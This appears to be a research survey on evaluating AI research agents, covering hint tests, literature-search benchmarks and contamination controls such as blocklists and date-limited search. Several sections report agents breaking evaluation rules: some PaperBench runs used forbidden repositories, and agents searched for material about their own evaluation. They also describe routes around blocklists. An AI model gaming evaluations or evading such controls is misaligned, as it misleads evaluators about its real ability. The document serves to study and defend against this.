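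xKG is a searchable collection of techniques and code built from 42 papers, excluding the repositories that PaperBench forbids. For each target paper, a pipeline built on o4-mini collects related papers from the reference list and the web, and keeps those with public code. It breaks each paper into techniques, links every technique to a piece of code, and runs the code until it works. During a task, the agent can look up an outline of the methods and code for individual techniques, and another model filters out irrelevant results.

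The collection raised average scores in every scaffold. With o3-mini, the simplest scaffold went from 17.9 to 24.6 out of 100, and the strongest, PaperCoder, went from 42.3 to 53.2. Each figure uses the best of three runs. The gains varied widely between papers. The simplest scaffold gained 24 points on a paper that analyses an existing training method and lost 0.15 on one about reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that papers which analyse or combine known techniques benefit more than papers that introduce new architectures, because the collection already covers the known techniques. This explanation makes sense, but the data are noisy. On one paper with a new architecture, the change ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 21.9, depending on the scaffold and model.

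Code was the most useful part of the collection. Removing it lowered PaperCoder's score by 4.6 points, compared with 2.1 for paper outlines and 1.1 for technique descriptions. This agrees with the advantage of pseudocode in the speedrun tests. But code helped only when it was relevant. Snippets that a model had tidied up but nobody had checked for relevance misled the agents, and in some failures the agent copied generic code where the target paper specified something different.

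The most informative result comes from two target papers that the researchers added later. On the first, the simplest scaffold scored 11.6 without the collection and 13.9 with the original version, which contained nothing chosen for that paper. It scored 44.6 after the researchers added 14 papers selected for the two new targets. On the second, the corresponding scores were 24.1, 31.7 and 42.5. Most of the gain on the first paper, and more than half on the second, came only after the researchers added the selected papers.

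That jump has another possible explanation. The pipeline searches for papers that share the target's techniques, and a later paper might reimplement the target's own method in a repository that PaperBench doesn't forbid. Some of what looks like help from related work could then be answer-specific knowledge, and the two can't be told apart from the scores.

General know-how also seems to help. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for MLE-bench with a small knowledge base that lists suitable models for each type of task, such as image classification or prediction from tables, with brief advice on using them. The agent consults it when writing its first solution. In tests on nine competitions, removing the knowledge base reduced the number in which the agent won medals from six (66.7%) to four (44.4%), and the average share of human competitors it beat from 82.4% to 76.1%.

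A difference of two medals is small and might not have appeared with a different nine competitions. Removing the agent's record of its own earlier attempts also lost two medals, and it lowered the share of competitors beaten slightly more than removing the knowledge base did, so notes made during the task helped at least as much as outside knowledge. Du and colleagues compiled the knowledge base partly from competition platforms, and MLE-bench consists of past competitions. Advice to use a certain model for a certain kind of image could therefore come from the winning entry in the competition the agent is attempting, rather than from general know-how.

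### Hint tests with models of 2026

Du and colleagues ran an on/off test with a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it covered standard recipes, not literature. No published test appears to give a 2026 model the key idea for a machine learning research task, or to switch its literature search on and off. A lesser-known test may exist, and two studies come close.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares an agent given a research paper with an agent given a structured record of the same research, which also lists rules of thumb and failed attempts. Both agents have the research, so the comparison measures the effect of its form, not the effect of having it. On all five tasks, the agent with the record made a useful first move sooner. On a task built around Rust programming problems, it committed to the idea of a hand-written code library after 9 minutes, while the agent with the paper took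 395 minutes to notice the same idea.

The agent with the record didn't always keep its early lead. On two tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the paper finished ahead. One task was to write a fast GPU routine that computes running totals. The agent with the record used ideas from it to score 0.47 within 11 minutes. The agent with the paper didn't score until minute 37, but it kept redesigning its routine and at about minute 48 found an input compression method that isn't in the record. With the older Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record finished ahead on both tasks. If this pattern holds more widely, supplied knowledge can hold back a strong agent by fixing its attention on known options, and designers have less reason to assume that a hint helps as models get stronger. Two tasks are too few to establish that.

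The other study is from laboratory science, but it has the clearest design. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asks agents to measure a material's thermal properties by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. In many tasks the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. When physics was missing, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time at its default setting, and GPT-6 Astra's did 94% of the time.

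Weston and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models one of three hints. General advice on good scientific practice produced a small gain for Opus only. Advice to widen the ranges, because the simulator might be wrong, changed nothing. The third hint described Astra's strategy of finding conditions where the simulator is accurate and relying on data from those. It improved the models' scores, which reward narrow ranges that contain the truth, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. But the ranges contained the truth barely more often, because they narrowed as the estimates improved. The hint worked best where following it took a single action, heating the sample gently. It didn't help with the glued joint, which requires reasoning about where in the sample heat flow is slowed.

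Weston and colleagues had written the third hint after studying Astra's behaviour on the test tasks, so they preregistered a repeat and ran it on newly generated tasks. The gains were similar, at 1.7 to 2.2 times. Machine learning hint tests could use the same safeguard, since someone who has seen the test can put more of the answer into a hint than they intend.

They also varied how much the models reasoned, without any hint. Opus improved by a factor of 23 at its maximum setting, compared with 2.5 from the hint, mainly by choosing which data to trust rather than by copying Astra's experiments. So at its default setting, Opus seemed to lack knowledge, but it could make up for this by reasoning longer. Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight models tested this way didn't improve with more reasoning. A hint test at a single reasoning setting can therefore make too little reasoning look like a lack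 of knowledge, and the size of the error depends on the model.

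## Measuring literature search as a skill of its own

Hint tests don't show whether an agent would have found the supplied knowledge on its own. The ResearchGym agents rarely searched, which suggests that an agent in the middle of an experiment may not try. Some benchmarks therefore test literature search without the experiment. They give the agent a research problem with the solution removed, and the agent must find the earlier papers that led to the solution. In a version of the training-speed task, the agent would read that training takes 40 minutes and needs to be faster, and a good reading list would include the optimiser paper.

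Problems without experiments take few resources to run, so a benchmark can use hundreds of them. Keeping the answer out of the search results is also easier, because the search tool only has to hide papers published after a certain date, and older related work stays available.

Early versions of this test gave the agent more help. *ResearchBench* (2025) supplies a list of papers, and the model picks the three most likely to inspire a solution. Its instructions illustrate inspiration with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, where the chain rule from calculus inspired a way to improve a multi-layer model's parameters from data. Picking from a list tests whether a model recognises a useful paper, but not whether it could find one. In MIR, another 2025 benchmark, the model retrieves the papers itself. *HyBIRD* (2026), which builds on MIR, explains why this is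 hard. A search about compressing models may return papers about compressing sentences, because the wording overlaps, instead of the useful papers about small models that learn from large ones.

### How INSPIRE builds its answer key

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *INSPIRE*, work backwards from a published solution:

1. They choose a later paper, called the target. They look for well-cited computer science papers and discard surveys. The 476 targets in the test set date from 2025 and 2026.
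2. They set a cutoff three months before the target first appeared online. The agent's search tool returns nothing posted after that date.
3. A language model turns the target's title and abstract into a brief of about 180 words. The brief covers the motivation, the limits of earlier approaches and what a solution should achieve, but leaves out the target's name, method and results.
4. Three models from different companies grade the target's references from before the cutoff. The graded references, ten at most, become the hidden answer key.

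A reference earns 7 points if it is the basis of the target's core method, 3 if it supplies a component and 1 if it is background. Tools and datasets earn roughly half as much. Graders mark down famous papers because any keyword search would find them. The key therefore mostly rewards specialised related work and gives little credit for general know-how. In the training-speed example, the optimiser paper would score well, but a classic paper on learning-rate schedules would score little or nothing.

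Ding and colleagues also check whether the brief gives away the target. A model without search tools tries to guess the paper, and they leave the brief out of the main results if the model names a paper with at least 50% confidence. This catches a recognisable paper more reliably than a recognisable method. In a development example about a type of spectral camera, the model couldn't name the target but inferred that the solution probably used Mamba, a neural network design. An agent that makes the same guess can search for Mamba papers directly, which is much easier than working out what the problem needs.

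### Papers surfaced, kept and ranked

The agent searches as often as its budget allows and submits up to ten papers, with the most useful first. It can lose points in three ways: its searches may never return a key paper, it may see the paper and leave it out, or it may include the paper too far down the list. The score, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over ten places), combines all three:

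nDCG@10 = [Σ g(s_j) / log₂(j + 1)] / [Σ g(y_j) / log₂(j + 1)]

Here s_j is the paper the agent put in position j, and g is the number of points it earns, which is zero for any paper outside the key. The denominator is the same sum for the best possible list, which ranks the key papers y_j from most points to fewest. The logarithm reduces the weight of lower positions, so first place counts in full, second place for 63% and third place for half.

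Suppose the 15-minute script had come with a paper, and the key contained three of its references: the optimiser paper (7 points), a paper on faster attention (3) and a paper on loading data (1). The best possible list scores 7 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 9.39 before normalising. Suppose an agent's searches return the optimiser and attention papers but not the data-loading paper. The agent's list leaves out the attention paper and puts the optimiser paper third, behind two irrelevant papers. That list scores 7/2 = 3.5 before normalising and 3.5/9.39 = 0.37 after.

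Ding and colleagues split the agent's lost score by stage, calculating the best score it could have reached at each one. If it had kept both papers it surfaced and ranked them in the best order, it would have scored (7 + 1.89)/9.39 = 0.95. If it had put the one paper it kept in first place, it would have scored 7/9.39 = 0.75. The agent therefore lost 0.05 by not surfacing a paper, 0.20 by dropping one it had surfaced and 0.37 by ranking the remaining one too low.

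### What the agents recovered

Ding and colleagues gave every model the same search tool and budget. In the table, "surfaced" and "kept" are the best scores still possible after each stage. The last column includes only targets with at least three papers in the key.

| Model | Surfaced | Kept | Final nDCG@10 | Found at least one | Found at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | 0.284 | 72.3% | 32.1% |
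| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.323 | 0.269 | 0.189 | 60.3% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.326 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 55.9% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.290 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 52.1% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 40.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 35.7% | 4.2% |

The best agent usually found one useful predecessor but rarely most of them. It found five on only 6.7% of the targets that had that many. Every model lost the most before selecting papers. Claude Opus 5 lost 0.52 because its searches didn't return key papers, 0.09 because it dropped papers it had seen, and about 0.10 through ranking. On 17.4% of targets, its searches returned no key papers.

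Making more tool calls didn't make up for searching poorly. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 34.7 calls per target, compared with 21.1 for Opus 5. Later searches were still useful, since halfway through a run the models had surfaced only 64% to 74% of their final total.

Search also seems trainable. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen on successful searches for earlier targets, and its score on the test set rose from 0.082 to 0.166. The share of targets for which it found nothing useful fell from 56.1% to 29.4%. Some of that gain could come from learning what this kind of answer key tends to contain, such as recent, specialised papers, and this wouldn't necessarily help in real research.

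### Asking the researchers themselves

A reference list only indirectly records what helped a project, so *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 lead authors about 207 of their own recent computer science papers. A model drafted the research question each project started with, and the lead authors corrected it. They also revised narrower questions about particular subfields, for a total of 894 questions. For each question, they reviewed cited papers and others that search programs had suggested, and labelled those that had advanced the project or could have, including papers they hadn't known about at the time. Of the papers they labelled useful for the subfield questions, 43.6% were not cited in the finished paper.

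Systems then searched a collection of about 191,000 papers, excluding for each question any published after the project's own paper. The main measure, Recall@20, is the share of the labelled papers that appear in a system's first 20 results. The best system, an embedding retriever, scored 0.48. It converts texts to lists of numbers and returns the papers whose numbers are closest to the question's. The best agent with a knowledge cutoff before all the projects scored 0.42. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents search no better than plain retrieval.

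That conclusion needs two qualifications. The 0.48 is the score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which also helped suggest the uncited papers that the authors labelled, so the answer key is probably biased towards it. The agents searched with a different retriever, Gemini Embedding 2, whose average over all the questions works out at about 0.44, so the gap between the best agent and its own search tool is only about 0.02.

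The agents in that comparison also ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, old models chosen because their training data predates every project. Newer models did better on the core questions. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol beat the retriever by 0.07 on 23 papers from before its knowledge cutoff and by 0.06 on 23 papers from after it, so memory of the papers probably doesn't explain its lead. On the subfield questions, though, no agent in this test beat the retriever. Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen most of the papers in training, still found only 51% of the labelled papers overall.

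Scores are low partly because useful papers don't look especially relevant. Papers that the authors rejected were at least as similar to the question as those they labelled useful, both in wording and by an embedding model's measure, so an agent using a similarity-based search tool sees both kinds mixed together.

Kim and colleagues also traced how agents handled individual questions. One question concerned the theory of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and they had labelled four papers as relevant to it. The o3 agent's first search returned two of them, in first and fifth place, and its second search returned one of them again. The agent made 20 more tool calls and then left both papers out of its final list. A simpler agent built on GPT-4.1 retrieved the same two papers and kept one.

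This agent found the papers but didn't select them. The most common problem across all the questions was that the agents' searches never returned the labelled papers. They missed about half of them, which agrees with INSPIRE.

The stage at which a search agent fails can depend on the kind of question. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents on 540 questions that each describe one particular paper. With short keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 88.1% of questions, but the agent answered only 24.6% correctly. In 277 failures, the paper had appeared and the agent never looked inside it. When Li and Zhao forced the agent to inspect a paper after each search, it made 27.4% more inspections, mostly of the wrong papers, and its accuracy stayed the same. The detailed descriptions in these questions provide search terms, but an agent given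 a brief with the solution removed has to guess what kind of solution to look for before it can search well.

### How far to trust the answer key

A citation-based key records one route to one solution. An agent's reading list might have led to a 12-minute script through a different method, but it scores zero if the target paper's researchers didn't cite those papers. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures recovery of one actual line of predecessors, which is narrower than scientific usefulness. Their key also leaves out references published more than four years before the target paper, so an agent gets no credit for finding older work that mattered.

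Reference lists are a noisy record even of that one route. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a model acting as judge rated only 51% of human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers chosen by the strongest automated rankers. This doesn't mean the rankers are better than people, because researchers cite papers for reasons other than topic, and ScholarCatalyst found that closeness of topic doesn't identify the papers that helped. A judge that rewards closeness of topic may give high ratings to the same papers a ranker selects.

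Expert judgement is incomplete too. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) asked annotators to choose a paper's four most important references and then showed them a model's suggestions. In about 21% of cases they said they had overlooked an important reference, and in about 78% they would have added at least one suggestion to a revised list. The suggestions may have swayed some annotators, but a list of four still omits papers that the same person would accept.

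Kim and colleagues checked human agreement on one paper with three author-annotators, where the coauthors recovered 43% to 60% of the first author's labels. They marked only about seven papers per question, which limits how many labels they could recover, and labelling suggested papers is easier than finding them among 191,000. Nobody knows what a very good human researcher would score on either benchmark, so the best agent's nDCG@10 of 0.284 doesn't show how close it is to expert search. The scores are more useful for comparing agents under identical conditions.

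Even those comparisons depend on the search tool. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one agent with each of three search engines over the same papers, using questions that each had a single correct paper. The agent found the paper 81.2% of the time with BM25, a keyword-matching method from the 1990s, and 49.3% with a retriever designed for questions that need reasoning. It wrote its searches as strings of keywords, which suited BM25. INSPIRE avoids unequal comparisons by giving every model the same tool, but a different tool might change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

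*RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) builds its answer key from relations between ideas across millions of full-text papers, rather than from a single paper's references. One idea may address a stated problem, generalise another idea or make it concrete. A system can therefore get credit for finding useful papers that a particular project never cited. This measures whether a system can find an idea with the right relation to a problem, but nobody has confirmed that the idea would have helped a project.

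### What the model may already remember

The date filter applies only to the search tool, so a model trained after the target paper appeared may remember it. Remembering the optimiser paper is legitimate prior knowledge, but an agent that remembers the target paper's reference list can search for those titles one by one, which contaminates its score. Ding and colleagues don't control for memory, so their scores can't be used to distinguish legitimate prior knowledge from contamination.

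The possible gain is large. On a subset of questions, Kim and colleagues gave a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent the finished paper's reference list, and its Recall@20 on the core questions rose from 0.39 to 0.74. Web access made almost no difference, although the finished paper appeared in the search results for 85 of the 203 questions. Agents evidently don't always exploit a paper that is available online. Without search, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.31 when given the finished paper's title and abstract, which shows how much a model can recall about a field's literature.

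### From a reading list to a result

Agents in the hint tests often failed to carry out ideas they had been given, which limits how much a good reading list can help them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined three agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that weak experiments were their biggest problem. A high search score is therefore weak evidence of research ability unless agents that search better also get better results.

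*TaxoBench* (2026) comes closest to showing such a link. Agents collect papers on a topic and organise them into a hierarchy, which the evaluators compare with one made by experts. Across seven agents, the correlation between search quality and how well the hierarchy matched the experts' was 0.89. But some correlation is almost guaranteed because the quality of a hierarchy is limited by the papers in it, and organising a survey is very different from running an experiment.

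In mathematics, access to literature can improve the result itself. *PACE* (2026) tested the same proof-writing agent without the web, with a frozen collection of older abstracts, and with the live web. The frozen collection improved all three measures of its proofs. The live web improved them further, but it may also have contained the published solutions. The test varied the agent's access to literature rather than its search skill. Literature may also help more in mathematics than in machine learning, because an agent can apply a known theorem as soon as it has read it, whereas it must implement and tune an optimiser.

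The evidence from AI research is more discouraging. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which covered only ideas, reports that agents that could retrieve extra papers proposed ideas further from their starting material, but the gap between them and human researchers hardly changed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents skimmed the literature in trial runs without extended reasoning. In the final runs, with much more reasoning, they reviewed it in depth and wrote better papers, but failed in the same ways. More reasoning affects every stage of a project, so this is weak evidence about search in particular.

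No published study appears to compare agents' scores on a search benchmark with their results in machine learning experiments. Evaluators could do this by giving the same agent one research task under three conditions: with no reading list, with the list it found itself, and with the papers from the hidden key. If the key's papers helped much more than the agent's own list, poor searching would be hurting its results. If the agent did no better with the key's papers than with no list, a better INSPIRE score would be unlikely to improve its research on that task.

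## Live web search with blocked pages

Evaluators can let an agent use the present-day web throughout a full research task and block only the pages that contain the answer. INSPIRE and ScholarCatalyst instead hide the answer with a date filter and don't include the experiment. In the training-speed task, an agent with live search could read the optimiser paper, install its code and look up an error message, but it couldn't open the repository with the 15-minute script. Among designs that test agents on problems with a published answer, blocking pages comes closest to a researcher's normal working conditions.

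### Compiling the list and enforcing it

The evaluators first list the pages that would reveal the answer, such as the original researchers' code and other people's reimplementations. They can then use a filter to block requests for those pages as the agent makes them, or leave the pages accessible and scan the run's log afterwards. If they scan the log, a person reads whatever the scan flags, and the evaluators void the runs that used a forbidden page.

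Blocking pages with a filter is safer because the agent never sees them and the run stays usable. But the filter has to cover every route to the web. A research agent usually has a command line as well as a browser, and can use it to copy a whole repository without opening a page. Search engines also show a short extract beside each address, so a filter that blocks a page but not its search result may still let the agent see the important line.

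A log scan is easier to build, but it detects a leak only after the answer has reached the agent. It also needs human review, because machine learning papers often print the address of their own code, and an agent can put a forbidden address into its log just by reading the paper it was given.

### Ten voided runs in PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) scanned agents' logs for use of blocked resources. The 20 papers to reproduce come from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Agents are given the paper but not its code. Each paper has a list of blocked resources, which contains the original researchers' repository and any other replications online. Agents may use the rest of the web, and their instructions describe using a listed resource as cheating. Starace and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted to measure whether agents can build complex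 experiments, which is harder than running existing code.

Their monitor searched the logs for forbidden terms and saved a few lines around each match for a person to check. They found that 10 of 646 runs had used a forbidden resource and set those runs' scores to zero.

That is 1.5% of runs, but the breaches were concentrated in a few models. The score tables mark six voided runs for Gemini 2.0 Flash, three for DeepSeek-R1 and one for GPT-4o. Each of these models made about 60 attempts, so Gemini broke the rule in about 10% of its runs. The tables mark none for o3-mini or for the two strongest agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Six of the ten breaches involved just two of the 20 papers, both about reinforcement learning. The average over all models and papers is a poor guide to how often the next model will break the rule, and these models are now old.

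Scoring the voided runs as zero hardly affected the results, since Gemini averaged only 3.2% and even the best agent in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. Starace and colleagues don't report what the ten runs would have scored, so it's unclear how much the forbidden code helped. It may not have helped much, because they found that the original repositories often contain bugs or cover only part of the paper. A zero also penalizes the agent rather than correcting its score, because it gives no credit for work the agent did without help. Repeating the run with the page blocked would give a better estimate of the agent's ability, but it costs more. Starace and colleagues put the price of one 12-hour run with o1 at about $400.

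A blocked list has the advantage that people can work under the same rule. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, and barred them from the listed sites too. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. However, the participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and either might have given them code from its training data.

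The agents had a similar loophole. Some papers require experiments on commercial models, so each agent received a key to OpenAI's models with $1,000 of credit. In principle, an agent could have asked one of those models to recall the original code without requesting a listed address.

Starace and colleagues thought the papers they used were too recent for early-2025 models to have learned the code in training, but warned that later models might. The papers are now two years old.

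### Switching the network off for grading

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends paper reproduction to other sciences. Despite its name, it comes from UniPat AI, not the organisation behind PaperBench. Most of its 93 tasks involve simulating antennas, optical devices, molecules or materials, and a few are in robotics. Wu and colleagues don't state whether agents may browse the web, and they describe no list of blocked pages.

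During grading, the evaluators delete any saved outputs, restore only the submitted package in a fresh environment, and rerun it with outbound network access off. Only results from this rerun can earn credit.

A clean rerun stops an agent from submitting numbers it copied, or a program that downloads them during grading. It doesn't stop an agent from submitting code it found online earlier, since copied code reruns as well as original code does. On the training-speed task, a clean rerun would confirm that the script takes 15 minutes, but not that the agent worked out how to make it that fast.

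Wu and colleagues also keep 81 of the 93 tasks private to limit contamination. This protects the task descriptions and grading criteria, but the source papers and any code other people have written from them are public.

### Three levels of leak

A monitor like PaperBench's detects only what is on its list. Measuring how much other contamination gets through requires examining the pages that agents retrieve. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* examines these pages for medical question sets, using agents that search repeatedly before they answer. The questions are very different from research tasks, but like agents working under a blocked list, these agents search a live web that contains the answers.

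The study detects each of its three levels of search-time contamination differently:

- **Benchmark metadata.** A search returns an address connected with the benchmark, such as its page on the dataset site Hugging Face. The researchers match the addresses in search results against a set of patterns, before the agent has opened anything.
- **Question context.** A page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer. The researchers find the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divide it by the length of the question.
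- **Explicit answer.** A page contains both the question and its answer. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether the retrieved text pairs the exact question with the correct answer.

The researchers checked the third detector against human labels. On 160 questions from one benchmark, it found 83% of the labeled leaks and raised no false alarms. On another benchmark, about 95% of its flags were correct.

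Among the search results for the training-speed task, the contest's home page would be metadata. A forum thread giving the target loss and the record time, but not how anyone reached them, would be context. The script itself would be the explicit answer.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose searches the researchers could inspect in full. The table shows how often it retrieved an explicit answer and how accurate it was with and without web search.

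| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |

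### How much the leaks raised scores

The study's main finding is that search-time contamination inflates performance on the HLE questions by up to 4%. This figure seems to be the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where no search returned a benchmark address (20.8%). The gap is weak evidence of inflation because the agent got 16 of those 77 questions right, and a few more correct answers would have closed it. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

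The table gives a firmer limit. Each leaked answer can add at most one correct answer, so leaks can't have raised the score by more than the share of questions with a leaked answer. On HLE this cap is 2 points, well below both the 4% and the 9 points the agent gained from searching. On MedXpertQA it's under 1 point, against a gain of 12. The caps are slightly too low because the detector misses some leaks, but most of the gain on these two benchmarks must have come from something other than pages that paired the question with its answer.

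MedMCQA is the serious case because it consists of old entrance-exam questions that many websites have copied. The agent answered about 95% of the 507 leaked questions correctly. If its accuracy on them would otherwise have matched its no-search accuracy of 72.5%, the leaks added about 5 points to its score, roughly a third of its gain from searching. This estimate is rough because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

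The two milder levels had no consistent effect. On four of the benchmarks, accuracy was higher on questions where a search had returned a benchmark address, and on the other two it was lower. On the 115 MedMCQA questions where the agent found the question's text without the answer, it scored only 62%, perhaps because it searched longest on the questions it found hardest. Partial leaks may help more in research tasks, because a thread about a training-speed record is likely to mention the method even if it gives no code, and the optimiser's name alone could save the agent hours.

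Context may still be worth monitoring as a warning. On four of the benchmarks, an agent that had seen the question's text was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely, at any later step, to see the answer. An evaluator watching a run live could step in before the agent sees the answer.

The researchers also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial systems. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It already knew nearly all the answers, scoring 97% without search, so search raised its accuracy only to 99%. Step Deep Research had a leak on 9 questions. Valyu, which appears to search curated sources, had none, but it did have leaks on questions written from PubMed, a database of medical papers that it can search. The study reports the leak rate on those questions as 78% in one place and 65 of 100 in another.

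These figures come from quizzes, so they can't be applied to machine learning research. No published study appears to have measured how often blocklists fail on machine learning tasks, or how much those failures raise scores.

### What a list misses

Designers block information by listing addresses, but the same information usually exists at many addresses, and even an unaltered document may have several. The *PaperBench* paper, for example, is available as a preprint, in a conference's proceedings and as a copy on OpenAI's servers.

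In the medical study, the patterns for finding copies of the questions cover flashcard sites, homework-help pages, document-sharing services, Facebook pages and a research article that reproduced some of them. The researchers still expect to have missed some sites. The patterns match every GitHub address and any address containing the word "test", which is acceptable for counting suspicious search results but far too broad for a blocked list. On a machine learning task, blocking GitHub would remove most of the public code that the design is supposed to leave available. The study also found that the address alone was a poor sign of whether a leak had helped.

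Paraphrases are harder to list than copies. A survey may summarise the winning method in a paragraph, and a follow-up paper must describe the method it improves on, often including the settings. Software libraries add successful techniques, sometimes under new names, so an agent can install the method along with the other software it needs. The designer would have to find all these pages before the test begins, and new ones keep appearing. ResearchGym blocked 160 addresses for five papers, which gives some idea of the work involved but not of how many pages the list missed.

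Suppose the blocklist for the training-speed task contains the contest's repository, every copy of it that the designer could find, and the record holder's blog post. The agent searches for ways to train a small language model faster on one GPU. The first result is the contest's repository, which the filter blocks. The second is a hobbyist's project that trains a small model on cooking recipes. The hobbyist took the training code from the 15-minute script, renamed the optimiser and never mentioned the contest, so nothing on the page matches the blocklist.

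The agent opens the project, replaces the recipes with the original web text, and gets a script that takes 16 minutes. On the scale that Zhao and colleagues used for the speedrun tasks, it scores (40 − 16) / (40 − 15) = 0.96. If the agent had found only the optimiser paper and reached 28 minutes through its own experiments, it would have scored 0.48. A log scan would pass both runs, and the first agent would appear twice as good at research.

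A similarity check like MLE-bench's would probably catch the copied script but miss an agent that read the hobbyist's code and wrote its own version. Evaluators could also have a model read every page the agent retrieved, as the medical study did. On a research task, some pages would fall between related work and the answer, but this model would still flag the recipe project, because that project leaves the agent almost nothing to work out.

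These gaps exist even if the agent is only looking for help with its task. METR reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had searched for material about the evaluation itself the month before. A rule in the instructions would not restrain such agents, and they could use a readable list of blocked pages to find the answer. The filter therefore needs to run outside the agent's machine, and the agent must not have access to the list.

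## Search limited to a date and frozen collections of papers

A date rule would have kept the recipe project away from the agent even though no blocklist mentioned it, because the project's copy of the script had to be made after the original. Clean search applies this rule to everything, so the agent may search only material that existed before the answer became public. If the search tool returns nothing newer, the designer only needs to know when the answer first appeared and no longer has to find every copy, paraphrase and follow-up paper.

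A date cutoff is only a proxy for whether a paper reveals the answer. It excludes later papers unrelated to the 15-minute script, and it admits an earlier paper by another group that happens to describe the same method.

### The admission rule

The designers of *PACE*, the proof-writing agent, write the rule as a formula. For each task t, the search tool may return

allowed(t) = { d ∈ D : public(d) < κ(t) }

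D contains the versions of arXiv papers whose release dates the designers could verify. Each d is one version, public(d) is the date it went online, and κ(t) is the task's cutoff. The formula selects all versions in D that went online before the cutoff. The inequality is strict, so if the records give the cutoff only as a day, the rule excludes that whole day.

The rule applies to versions because papers change. Suppose the optimiser paper went online in March and the 15-minute script in June, and an October revision of the paper added that the record holder used its optimiser. The paper is older than the answer, but its current text gives part of the answer away, so the agent gets the March version.

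The cutoff has to be the first date on which anyone could have read the answer, which is often months before a journal prints it. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), a set of biomedical research tasks, dated each study by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. INSPIRE sets its cutoff three months before the target paper, which helps exclude ideas that circulated in drafts but also hides more of the related work.

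A designer can also set different date limits for different materials. *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on official statistics published at regular intervals. The agent gets the numbers up to and including the current period but only the reports from earlier periods, because the current report contains the answers. A machine learning task could similarly supply a new dataset while limiting papers to an earlier date.

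### From query to result

Suppose the agent in the training-speed task searches for "faster optimiser for small language models", with a cutoff of 1 June. A tool that combined the safeguards in PACE and BioStudyBench would work like this:

1. **Query.** The query goes to a program outside the agent's machine, which adds the cutoff for this task. The agent can choose the search words and the number of results but can't change the date.
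2. **Date check.** The program asks the paper database for items from before the cutoff, then checks the date of every item it gets back. Li and colleagues added the second check because databases often enter 1 January when they know only the year. A study from August 2026 can therefore look seven months older than it is.
3. **Historical version.** For each paper that passes, the program selects the latest version from before the cutoff. PACE's tool returns that version's title, abstract and date, but not the body of the paper.
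4. **Forward links.** The program removes lists of later papers that cite the result. Otherwise the agent could go from the optimiser paper straight to the paper that describes the 15-minute script.
5. **No fallback.** If nothing passes, or the database fails to respond, the agent gets no results. The program never substitutes the current version of a paper or a search of the live web.

The agent must also have no other way to reach the web. PACE gives it no tool for opening pages and blocks any search that the model's provider runs on its own servers. Its search program stores each result, so a repeated query returns the same text and a reviewer can later check what the agent saw.

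### Why a search engine's date filter is not enough

A much easier approach is to let the agent use an ordinary search engine with a date limit. Google accepts "before:" and a date in a query, and DuckDuckGo lets the user choose a range of dates. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events and the site later records the outcome. Researchers often test forecasting systems on questions with known outcomes, which works only if the system can't look the outcome up.

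The test covered 393 questions settled between 2021 and 2025. For each one, a language model wrote 10 to 20 queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages that the search engine dated before the day the question opened. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated the pages from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the page contained later information strong enough to support a confident guess, and a 4 meant it gave the answer.

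| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
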